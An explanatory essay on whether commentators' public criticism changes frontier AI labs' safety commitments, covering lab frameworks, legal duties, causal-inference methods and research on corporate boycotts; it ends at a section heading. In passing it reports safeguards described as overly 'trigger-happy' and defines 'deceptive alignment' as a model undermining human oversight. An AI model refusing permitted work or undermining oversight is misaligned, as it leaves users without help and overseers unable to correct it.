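# Do public statements by prominent AI commentators change what frontier AI labs do about their safety commitments?

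## What safety commitments are, and what it would mean to change them

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). All of them have made safety commitments, which are public promises to do or not do certain things for the sake of safety. Writers, scientists, former employees and campaigners argue in public about these promises, and sometimes a lab changes course soon afterwards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic reversed a policy of covertly weakening its new model's help with advanced AI development within about two days of the first complaints. But no lab paused after the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked for a six-month halt to training the strongest systems.

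### Company safety frameworks

Most of the argument concerns safety frameworks, in which a lab lists the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and says what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the response starts, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company promised in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic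 no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the competitor has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them.

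OpenAI published the first version of its equivalent in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may not release such a model without sufficient safeguards. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

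OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

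Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and "deceptive alignment", meaning a model that works to undermine human oversight. This summary comes from *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, an anonymous blog critical of the industry. The post attributes the resemblance between the three frameworks partly to a small pool of safety researchers who move between labs. There is also some direct evidence of copying. In footnotes to its 2025 text, OpenAI credits Meta's framework for part of its criteria and notes that its new reports parallel Anthropic's. A lab can therefore revise a commitment because a rival did, with no commentator involved.

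### Charters, pledges to governments and contracts

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, predates all the frameworks. In it OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, though OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

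Other commitments are pledges to governments. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. These included attack-style testing before release, public documentation of each model, and watermarks on AI-generated audio and images (Wei, Moulange and colleagues, *Lab Statements on AI Governance*). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework when it reported its progress on this pledge.

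The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

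Labs can also write limits on use into their contracts, but the customer has to agree to them. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restriction, and the dispute went to court, as The Next Web recounted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

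### Who can change them, and what the law adds

Outside critics have no vote on any of these texts. The people who do have one differ from document to document.

| Commitment | Who can change it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the CEO or a delegate decides; the board can reverse the decision | Voluntary |
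| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | Voluntary |
| Pledges to governments | Companies and governments together, though any company can stop complying | Voluntary |
| Limits on use in contracts | The lab and its customer | Contract law |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect part of its board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of staff appointed by the company's leadership. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. At both companies, a critic who wants the commitments reworded has to persuade the chief executive or someone who can influence the chief executive.

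Part of this has had legal force since January 2026. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

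The AI Downside therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody outside a company can enforce its framework. But the legal duty covers fewer promises than one might expect. OpenAI's designated framework under California law is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for AI models. OpenAI may revise it, but must publish material changes with a justification within 30 days. The instruction to halt development is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI keeps for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's specific definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Labs can still rewrite most of their promises to pause or to hold a model back in development, which are the ones commentators care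 about most.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from those covering criminal sentencing tools to the labs' voluntary commitments. Rost included the voluntary commitments because they are the mechanism that actually applies to the most capable systems, though he grants that their institutional design is the weakest of the six. If Rost is right, public pressure fills the role that a regulator has in other industries, or at least nothing else does.

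### Four decisions a statement might affect

A lab makes at least four kinds of decision about a safety commitment. They differ in how much they demand of the lab and often in who makes them, so asking only whether criticism changed anything is too coarse.

A lab can adopt a new commitment, as Anthropic did in September 2023. It can also invoke an existing one, which means acting on a promise it has already made. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. OpenAI did it on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold. Outsiders cannot easily influence such a decision because they have not seen the test results. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the finding rests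 on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so an argument for caution could decide a close case.

The remaining two decisions are to tighten a commitment and to weaken or drop it. Anthropic tightened its commitments in April 2026, when it gave its Trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Dropping its unconditional promise to pause weakened them in the ordinary sense of the word, even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

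Many revisions tighten some commitments and loosen others. In April 2025 OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category and removed political persuasion from the framework. In July 2026 Anthropic committed to disclosing when it redacts a public risk report. In the same revision, it stopped guaranteeing the fully unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. Scoring a whole version as "stricter" or "looser" would misdescribe these revisions, so versions have to be compared clause by clause.

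Criticism, or the expectation of it, may also stop a lab from weakening a promise it would otherwise have weakened. That success would not appear in a changelog, which records only the changes the lab made.

### Who speaks

A commentator here is someone whose public statements on AI reach a wide or expert audience and who does not decide the lab's policy. Columnists and bloggers have readers, some of them inside the labs, but seldom know anything the company does not. Eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's models, are hard to dismiss as uninformed. Former employees can describe how decisions were really made, which makes them more awkward for a company than better-known outsiders. Organised letters show that many people support a demand, but the demand has to be simple enough for every signatory to accept.

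Prominent commentators tend to speak at the same time, so even if criticism plainly caused a reversal, it would be hard to tell whose criticism did. In June 2026, for example, Goldman quoted critics including Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, Dean Ball, a policy fellow who had advised the White House, and Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led a research effort at Anthropic.

Current lab employees are a borderline case. Most of them do not decide policy, so they fit the definition, and some speak in public. Andrej Karpathy, a month after announcing that he had joined Anthropic, praised its new model on X but added that its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". But employees can also put pressure on a company in other ways. At Anthropic they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company expects those who read the unredacted risk reports to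 object if the public version is misleading. At OpenAI they can request a summary of test results and raise concerns through a formal procedure. They can also resign. When employees protest publicly and the company concedes, their public statements may have been the least important part of the protest, so it makes sense to count such cases separately from outside commentary.

### How words could reach a decision

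Commentators can change a lab's commitments most directly by persuading a leader who reads their arguments. In the one documented case of readers' comments changing a framework, the change was small. Anthropic (2026) reported that readers pointed out two unclear passages after the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Within six weeks the company had clarified that its threshold for automated AI research meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity, and that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Anthropic described neither edit as a significant change of substance, although its changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Persuasion can also spread larger ideas over years. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that its approach draws on the proposal for responsible scaling policies that METR,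 an independent evaluation group, introduced.

Criticism can also influence a lab through its employees. Labs depend on researchers whom their rivals want to hire, and a statement that makes those researchers ashamed of their employer, or worried about what it is building, may harm the company more than the resulting press coverage does.

Customers can also put pressure on labs, though probably more over some complaints than others. A developer whose tool has secretly become worse has a reason to switch to a competitor the same day. A promise to halt development at some future threshold doesn't affect what that developer buys this week, so customers would probably enforce it weakly. Customers also don't always want more caution, and may leave because the safeguards are too strict.

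Commentary may affect a lab through regulators and courts. According to GovAI, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Once a framework has legal force, a journalist who documents a breach gives enforcers evidence. OpenAI's procedures already list notification "from regulators or the press" among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident.

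Finally, investors may worry that a scandal will bring lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the June 2026 release, and it went public that November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). A listed company has more shareholders who might worry about a scandal, but some might also want the promise weakened, because pausing a training run delays revenue.

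## How influence can be told from coincidence

Suppose a group of scientists publishes a letter asking a lab to tighten its safety framework, and three weeks later the lab does so. The letter may have caused the change, but the timing alone does not prove it. If the lab had already decided on the change when the letter appeared, the letter cannot have been the cause. If the lab decided later, the letter is a possible cause, but so is everything else that happened before the decision.

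To claim that the letter mattered is to claim that the lab would have acted differently without it, and nobody can observe what the lab would have done. The political scientist Andrew Bennett describes the same difficulty with university scholarships in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*. Counting the scholarship holders who graduated is easy, but finding out how many would have found other money and graduated anyway is much harder. One of his suggestions is to ask which courses the students were considering before they heard of the scholarship. The equivalent for a lab is to check what its draft policies contained before the letter appeared, but outsiders seldom see those drafts.

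Influence can also be partial. Without the letter, the lab might still have made the change, but two months later or in a weaker form. In that case, the letter affected only the timing or strength of the change.

### Ways to be misled

A public statement and a change in a lab's safety commitments can have a common cause. *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories* (Van Evera, 1997) illustrates this problem with sales of mittens and snow blowers in the northern United States, which rise and fall together because winter drives both. Similarly, a security incident can give commentators something to write about and a lab something to fix. The Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI a reason to rewrite its framework in August 2026, whether or not any commentator wrote about it.

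The lab may also have planned the change already. Brittney Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate compliance document just before California's SB 53 took effect. If a commentator had demanded such a document a few weeks earlier, the demand would have seemed to cause its publication, even though the law had set the date.

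Sometimes a lab's planned change causes the commentator's statement. A commentator who hears that a lab is about to tighten a rule has an honest reason to call for it at once, because the subject is topical and the demand looks likely to succeed. Bennett therefore advises dating a change from when anyone could first have known it was planned, including through leaks and rumours. For example, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, *Time*'s exclusive included a reaction from Chris Painter, the director of METR, as Engadget noted in *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Painter had presumably heard about the change before the public did, though he was responding to it rather than demanding it.

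People also remember the letters that preceded action and forget the rest. In a passage quoted on Richard Carrier's blog, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller observed that forgetting failed predictions makes the successful ones seem more surprising. Failed warnings are easy to find. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that companies were retreating from their pledges while the computer scientist Stuart Russell was warning a UN conference of "big, flashing red warning lights."

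Influence is also hard to tell from coincidence in other fields. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Both were long, expensive and well organised, but Congress passed the health care law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought luck might explain most of the difference. Someone who studied only the health care campaign could have credited its success to tactics that the climate campaign had also used.

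Labs' statements about their own motives are evidence, but they can't be taken at face value. A company may credit its critics because it wants to seem responsive, or deny their influence because it doesn't want to encourage the next campaign. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend treating the evidence as "this source stated X" rather than as X itself. In their example, a president's adviser says that Congress passed a pension reform because the president appealed to the public. If the real reason was bribery, the adviser would have every incentive to tell the same story. The adviser's account is therefore evidence for the public appeal only to the extent that we'd expect to hear it less often if bribery was the reason. The same applies when a lab writes "we listened to your feedback". Critics are biased too, and Teles and Schmitt note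 that many groups will present themselves as the decisive force behind any legislative success.

Finally, influence is hard to identify when several pressures act at once and each would be enough alone. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the day news broke of a Pentagon ultimatum, but cited competition as its reason. If either pressure would have been enough, Anthropic would have dropped the promise even without the other. Asking whether it would have kept the promise without the ultimatum, and then whether it would have done so without the competition, would therefore wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

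Fairfield and Charman deal with mixed motives by making each mixture a separate hypothesis. For two possible motives, they list five hypotheses: predominantly one, both but mostly one, both about equally, both but mostly the other, and predominantly the other. It is hard to find evidence that would distinguish "mostly criticism" from "criticism and competition about equally", and for many policy changes there may not be any.

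### How often chance alone would produce a match

Even without these problems, labs change their policies often enough for coincidences to be common. For example, if three labs together made 12 notable policy changes a year, at random times unrelated to critics, any 30-day period would contain about one change on average (12 × 30/365 ≈ 0.99).

To get from that average to a probability, cut the 30 days into a large number of short slices, *n*. Each slice has a chance of about 0.99/*n* of containing a change, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − 0.99/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−0.99), or 37%. The chance of at least one change in the 30 days after any given letter is therefore

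1 − exp(−12 × 30/365) ≈ 63%.

A letter about gardening would have the same 63% chance. For a window of three days the formula gives about 9%.

Any change at any of the three labs counts as a success in these figures. A stricter standard makes them much lower. The table assumes that the three labs are equally active and that one change in ten would happen to grant what the letter asked for.

| What counts as a success | Average per year | Chance within 3 days | Chance within 30 days |
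|---|---|---|---|
| Any change at any of the three labs | 12 | 9% | 63% |
| Any change at the lab the letter addressed | 4 | 3% | 28% |
| A change at any of the three that grants the demand | 1.2 | 1% | 9% |
| A change at the addressed lab that grants the demand | 0.4 | 0.3% | 3% |

If any change to a lab's safety commitments counts as a response, a change long after a commentator's statement is almost no evidence of influence. A late change can still be good evidence if it closely matches what the commentator asked for. A lab meeting a specific demand after a month is about as unlikely by chance as a lab making any change within three days.

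When a lab makes a change that a commentator demanded, the match is stronger evidence of influence if the demand was specific. Almost any revision would satisfy a letter that asked a lab to "take safety seriously", so a match could easily be coincidence. A match would be more telling if the letter had asked the lab to let at least 200 employees read its unredacted risk reports, because hardly any revisions would satisfy that. But even a match with a very specific demand is weak evidence if the lab was likely to make the change anyway, for example because a law was about to require it.

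Quick responses are hard to judge as evidence because people notice them for being quick. Suppose commentators publish 20 letters in a year, with no overlap between the three-day periods that follow them. If policy changes occur at random at a rate of 12 a year, the chance that at least one follows a letter within three days is 1 − exp(−12 × 60/365), or 86%. Diaconis and Mosteller called the general principle the law of truly large numbers. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* says that with a large enough sample, "any outrageous thing is likely to happen". The chance falls to about 6% if we count only changes that grant a letter's demand at the lab it addressed.

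The true rate of change is hard to determine. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report, which found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. That is at least 12 events across the industry that year, not counting changes to usage policies, product safeguards or contracts. If the events fell at random, a letter to the whole industry would have at least the 63% chance shown in the table's top row.

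Labs tend to change policies around model releases, summits and the dates when laws take effect, and commentators tend to write at the same times, so chance matches around those times will be more common than the formula implies. The formula also covers only pure coincidence. If a breach on Monday prompts an angry essay on Tuesday and a new rule on Thursday, the three-day figure of 9% is irrelevant, because the breach made both likely.

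A quick change after criticism can be evidence for or against influence, depending on how long that kind of change takes to make. A company can switch off a product feature in an afternoon, so a reversal within two days of the first complaints fits well with influence. But Anthropic needs its board's approval to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a long and carefully worded revision of that policy appeared two days after an open letter, Anthropic would most likely have written it before the letter came out.

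### Hoops and smoking guns

Base rates help with a large set of cases. For a single case, political scientists use process tracing, which means searching the sequence of events for evidence that should exist if one explanation is true but not if its rivals are. Bennett compares it to detective work. The researcher lists possible causes and follows each one forward to see whether it led to the next step, then works backward from the outcome to whatever came immediately before it. At each step, the researcher asks who would have had to tell what to whom, and when.

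An explanation with several steps can be tested at several points. For example, someone might claim that an essay upset a lab's researchers, who complained to executives, who then changed the policy. Van Evera points out that a chain with three links contains six testable claims: the three links, the two connections that skip a step, and the connection from the first event to the last. If the researchers were complaining before the essay came out, the first link fails even though the other two hold.

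Van Evera grades a test by how certain and how unique its prediction is. A prediction is certain to the extent that the explanation cannot be true if the prediction is false, and unique to the extent that other explanations do not predict the same thing.

A hoop test checks something that must be true if a claim is true, but could also be true if the claim is false. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If not, the accused is innocent, but being in the state proves very little. Two hoop tests for the claim that the letter caused the lab's decision are whether the lab was still undecided when the letter came out and whether somebody involved in the decision knew about the letter.

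A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were false, but that might not turn up even if it were true. A suspect found holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is almost certainly guilty, but many murderers are never seen with one. For a lab, the closest equivalent would be an internal message, written before the announcement, in which an executive proposes the change and gives the essay as the reason. Distinctive wording that the lab could only have taken from the critic would also be strong evidence.

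Van Evera also describes evidence that would settle the matter either way, such as a security camera recording of bank robbers' faces. He calls evidence that settles nothing alone a "straw in the wind", and says researchers usually have to work with this kind. That is surely true for anyone studying AI labs, whose internal deliberations mostly stay private.

A chief executive who publicly thanks critics has not necessarily been influenced by them, because many executives would thank them in any case. Historians have argued for decades over a similar problem. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II held a belligerent meeting with his military leaders, and some historians took the record of it as conclusive evidence of a German plot to start a major war. Critics of that view replied that the Kaiser often blew off steam by saying things he didn't mean, so the meeting would not have been surprising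 even without a plot.

If a lab's changelog doesn't mention critics, that is only weak evidence that they had no influence, because labs have little reason to mention them even when they mattered. Historians have a similar dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Some conclude that there was no conspiracy because no diary or archive mentions one, while believers answer that good conspirators leave no records. Van Evera argues that the two sides disagree about how certain a conspiracy was to leave a record.

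The tests are also only as good as the generalisations behind them. James Mahoney (2012) argued that when there is considerable doubt about those generalisations, hoop tests and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests. For example, if a lab changes its framework two days after a public statement, the claim that the statement influenced the change seems to fail a hoop test, because a lab cannot rewrite its framework in two days. But if a few determined people could do it over a weekend, failing the test makes influence less likely without ruling it out.

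### Putting numbers on one piece of evidence

Fairfield and Charman would do without the named tests, since evidence comes in every degree of strength. What matters is how much likelier the evidence is if one explanation is true than if another is, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that a policy change has four possible main reasons: a public statement, a security incident, an existing plan and a rival lab's example. With no grounds for preferring any of them, each has a probability of 25%, so the odds that the statement was the main reason are 1 to 3. A reporter then learns that the lab's executives met to discuss the statement the day after it appeared. Suppose such a meeting would happen in 80% of cases where the statement was the main reason and 20% of cases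 where it wasn't. The meeting is then four times as likely if the statement was the main reason, so the odds rise to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%.

Out of 100 changes like this one, the statement would matter in 25, and executives would meet in 20 of those. They would also meet in 15 of the 75 cases where the statement didn't matter. The statement would therefore matter in 20 of the 35 cases with a meeting, or 57%.

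The meeting raises the probability from 25% to 57% but doesn't settle the matter. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels, which they consider noticeable but far from decisive. They suggest about 30 decibels for decisive evidence, the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. That is a ratio of 1,000, which would raise the probability in this example above 99%.

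A second piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability from 57% to 84%, but only if it was independent of the first. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant whose story matches an earlier newspaper article, perhaps because the informant had read it. Similarly, two reporters who spoke to the same company spokesman in effect provide one piece of evidence.

The same formula can account for timing. If chance alone gives a 63% probability of a change within 30 days, a change in that period would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.63, or about 1.6, even if the letter was certain to produce one. For a change within three days, the ratio could be as high as 11. These ratios compare influence with coincidence, and if the alternative is that a security incident prompted both the letter and the change, the ratio could be close to 1 however quickly the change followed.

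One objection is that all these numbers are guesses. Fairfield and Charman accept that assigning them involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", and Bennett advises checking how far the answer depends on the starting point. Here, someone who began at even odds would finish at 80% after hearing about the meeting, while someone who began at 1 to 9 would finish at 31%. The calculation can't settle who is right, but it does show that they agree on how strong the meeting is as evidence and disagree about how often labs listen to critics.

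Bennett also points out that evidence can fit an explanation and still make it less likely, if the evidence fits a rival explanation better. For example, the long revision that appears two days after a letter fits the claim that the letter worked, but it fits much better with the explanation that the revision was already planned.

### Six questions to ask of each case

1. Did the decision precede the statement? The date that matters is when the lab decided, which may be weeks before the announcement. Drafts, board approvals and legal deadlines can help to establish it. If the lab had already decided, the statement did not cause the decision, though an earlier statement or a private warning might have.

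2. Does the change match the demand? A match counts for more when the demand was unusual and the lab adopted its details. A lab that grants something adjacent to the demand may be responding to critics as cheaply as it can, or to something else entirely.

3. What else happened? Incidents, rival launches, new laws, government threats and staff protests all belong on the list. Bennett warns that leaving out one plausible explanation can distort the assessment of the others. He also says that researchers commonly investigate their favourite explanation in depth and its rivals only briefly.

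4. What did the lab say? It matters when the lab said it, to whom, and whether it would have said the same thing had the critics been irrelevant. An admission that embarrasses the company is worth more than a graceful one.

5. Did the change last? Teles and Schmitt contrast American airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition, with the tax reform of 1986, which came apart bit by bit over the years. If a lab quietly drops a concession, critics achieved less than they seemed to. But a concession that disappears as soon as attention moves on may also be a sign that attention was what had produced it.

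6. What did comparable labs do? If a rival that nobody had criticised made the same change in the same month, a common cause becomes more likely. Comparisons of this kind are never clean, because labs copy each other and read criticism aimed at their competitors, so a letter to one lab may have influenced both.

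## What research on protests, boycotts and the press has measured

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that randomises criticism of an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from sociologists, who have recorded how other companies responded to protests and boycotts, and from political scientists, who have tested whether news stories and opinion pieces change what people discuss and believe. Both kinds of research are relevant to an open letter to a lab, which is partly a protest and partly journalism.

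### Bargaining with a company

Economists call it private politics when activists press a company directly instead of asking a legislature to regulate it. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, modelled such a campaign as a demand, a promised reward if the company complies, and a threat of harm if it refuses. The reward might be public praise, and the harm might be a boycott or months of bad press.

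In a much simplified version, the company should give in when

cost of the demand < expected harm from the campaign + value of the reward.

Suppose a demand would cost a company $10 million to meet. Refusing carries a one-in-five chance that the campaign will cost it $30 million, an expected loss of $6 million, and agreeing would earn praise worth $2 million. The company refuses, because agreeing is worth only $8 million to it. It would agree to a demand that cost $5 million, so activists have a reason to ask for less than they want.

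In the full model, Baron and Diermeier find that activists should demand less when campaigning is expensive and set a higher standard for a company that is more responsive or already behaves better. A lab with a good safety record can therefore expect critics to ask more of it than of a rival with a bad one.

Later theorists added other players. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a study of the "radical flank" effect, uses the example of Staples, an office-supplies chain that faced both Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network. Pressure from the Rainforest Action Network made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for the company. Similarly, if one group demanded a complete halt to AI training and another asked for outside audits, a lab might agree to the audits. The first group would then seem to have failed even though its pressure had helped.

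According to *Political Polarization and Nonmarket Strategy over the Policy Life Cycle*, an industry resists activists more strongly if it will be able to lobby against legislation, even before legislation is a realistic prospect. Its resistance weakens as public concern rises.

These models predict the direction of each effect. They don't say how much harm a campaign really does.

### What protests do to share prices

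Share prices offer one way to measure the harm. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, has studied them for both protests and boycotts. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, built on earlier work in which he and Sarah Soule collected 342 protests against listed American companies that the *New York Times* had reported between 1962 and 1990. They first estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market, using 239 days of earlier prices. They then calculated, for each day around the protest,

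abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α and β describe the company's normal relationship with the market. Adding up the daily figures gives the total gain or loss that the market can't explain.

| Period | All 342 protests | 274 protests with no other major company news |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days before to 5 days after | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 5 days before to 5 days after | −0.49% | −0.24% |
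| The day before and the day itself | −0.27% | −0.30% |

King and Soule found that companies' share prices fell by about 1% around protests. The fall shrank to 0.4% when they left out protests that coincided with other news, such as lawsuits, layoffs and earnings announcements. Other news may therefore account for more than half of the apparent effect.

The longer period starts 20 days early because news of a planned protest can leak, but it also takes in whatever scandal provoked the protest. The two-day figure is less exposed to both problems. It is about 0.3% in either sample, which is small but statistically significant. A change that small would be impossible to see in a single case, since the longer-period returns had a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points.

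The subject of the protest mattered more than its size. Protests about labour or consumer issues were associated with returns four to six points lower than protests about other things, perhaps because investors feared trouble with workers or customers. Neither the number of protesters nor the number of organisations behind them made a significant difference. Each extra paragraph in the *Times* was associated with a further fall of a tenth of a point, although a serious grievance would attract longer articles and would worry investors regardless of the coverage. Companies that had already been in the news a lot lost less, and King and Soule suggested this was because investors already knew about their faults.

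Famous supporters seem to help only indirectly. King's 2011 study of boycotts found that celebrity endorsements and public demonstrations brought a boycott more press coverage but did not themselves affect the share price. The coverage did lower it. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reported a fall of nearly 1% for each day of national print coverage.

King and Soule did not check whether any of the companies in their sample changed its behaviour. A falling share price gives executives a reason to change what the company does, but other considerations may outweigh it.

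### Which companies give in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined whether companies conceded to boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. King later wrote, more cautiously, that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession.

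Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. He also said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, and that media attention matters more than the number of people who sign a petition. If the same is true of open letters to AI labs, extra signatures on an already long list add very little unless they bring the letter more news coverage.

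Danye Wang, an accounting professor, used data on store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020 to measure how shoppers reacted to media coverage. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that consumer pressure rarely worked, and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power. This fits King's finding about sales.

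The 37% figure is the share of boycotted companies that conceded, and some of them might have made the same change without a boycott. King's sample can't show how many, because it includes no companies that weren't boycotted. It also leaves out boycotts that newspapers didn't cover, most of which probably achieved nothing.

Some companies also gave up little when they made concessions. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over a television advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and also announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority-owned businesses. Neither step required it to stop developing its main product.

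Other concessions take so long that a study of quick responses would miss them. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* describes a 2011 resolution in which an activist shareholder group asked McDonald's to replace its foam cups. The resolution failed but won enough votes to get the company's attention, and within two years McDonald's began using paper cups in its American stores. The company may also have had other reasons to switch during that time.

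### Good publicity as an answer to criticism

A company can respond to its critics without meeting any of their demands. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows the group considered indecent. Two months later Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 boycotts of companies between 1990 and 2005. They counted each company's press releases about good works, such as disaster relief, environmental programmes and support for the arts, in the six months before and after the boycott began. They compared each company with one that had not been boycotted but was similar in size, reputation and number of earlier announcements.

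The boycotted companies went from an average of 2.42 announcements to 3.37. The comparison companies went from 2.61 to about 2.41. The difference between the two changes is

(3.37 − 2.42) − (2.41 − 2.61) ≈ 1.15 extra announcements.

In McDonnell and King's statistical model, announcements increased by more than 50% relative to the comparison group. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of announcements. None of the press releases issued after a boycott mentioned the boycott.

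The comparison group makes this stronger evidence of influence than the 37% concession rate, but only of influence over publicity. McDonnell and King found no significant change in how much money the companies gave away per announcement or how often they worked with other organisations. The companies may have done more good works of the usual size, or announced more of the ones they were already doing. The study also doesn't show that publicity replaced concessions, since a company could offer both.

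Companies that had often issued such announcements before a boycott generally issued more of them under pressure. But among the companies that had made the most announcements beforehand, the most admired were the least likely to respond with four or more new ones. McDonnell and King think these companies felt that their reputation already protected them.

For an AI lab, the equivalent would be a new research grant or a blog post about child safety in the weeks after a letter demanding a pause. The letter may well have caused the blog post, but it would be wrong to count the post as a change in the lab's safety commitments.

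### Stories published on random dates

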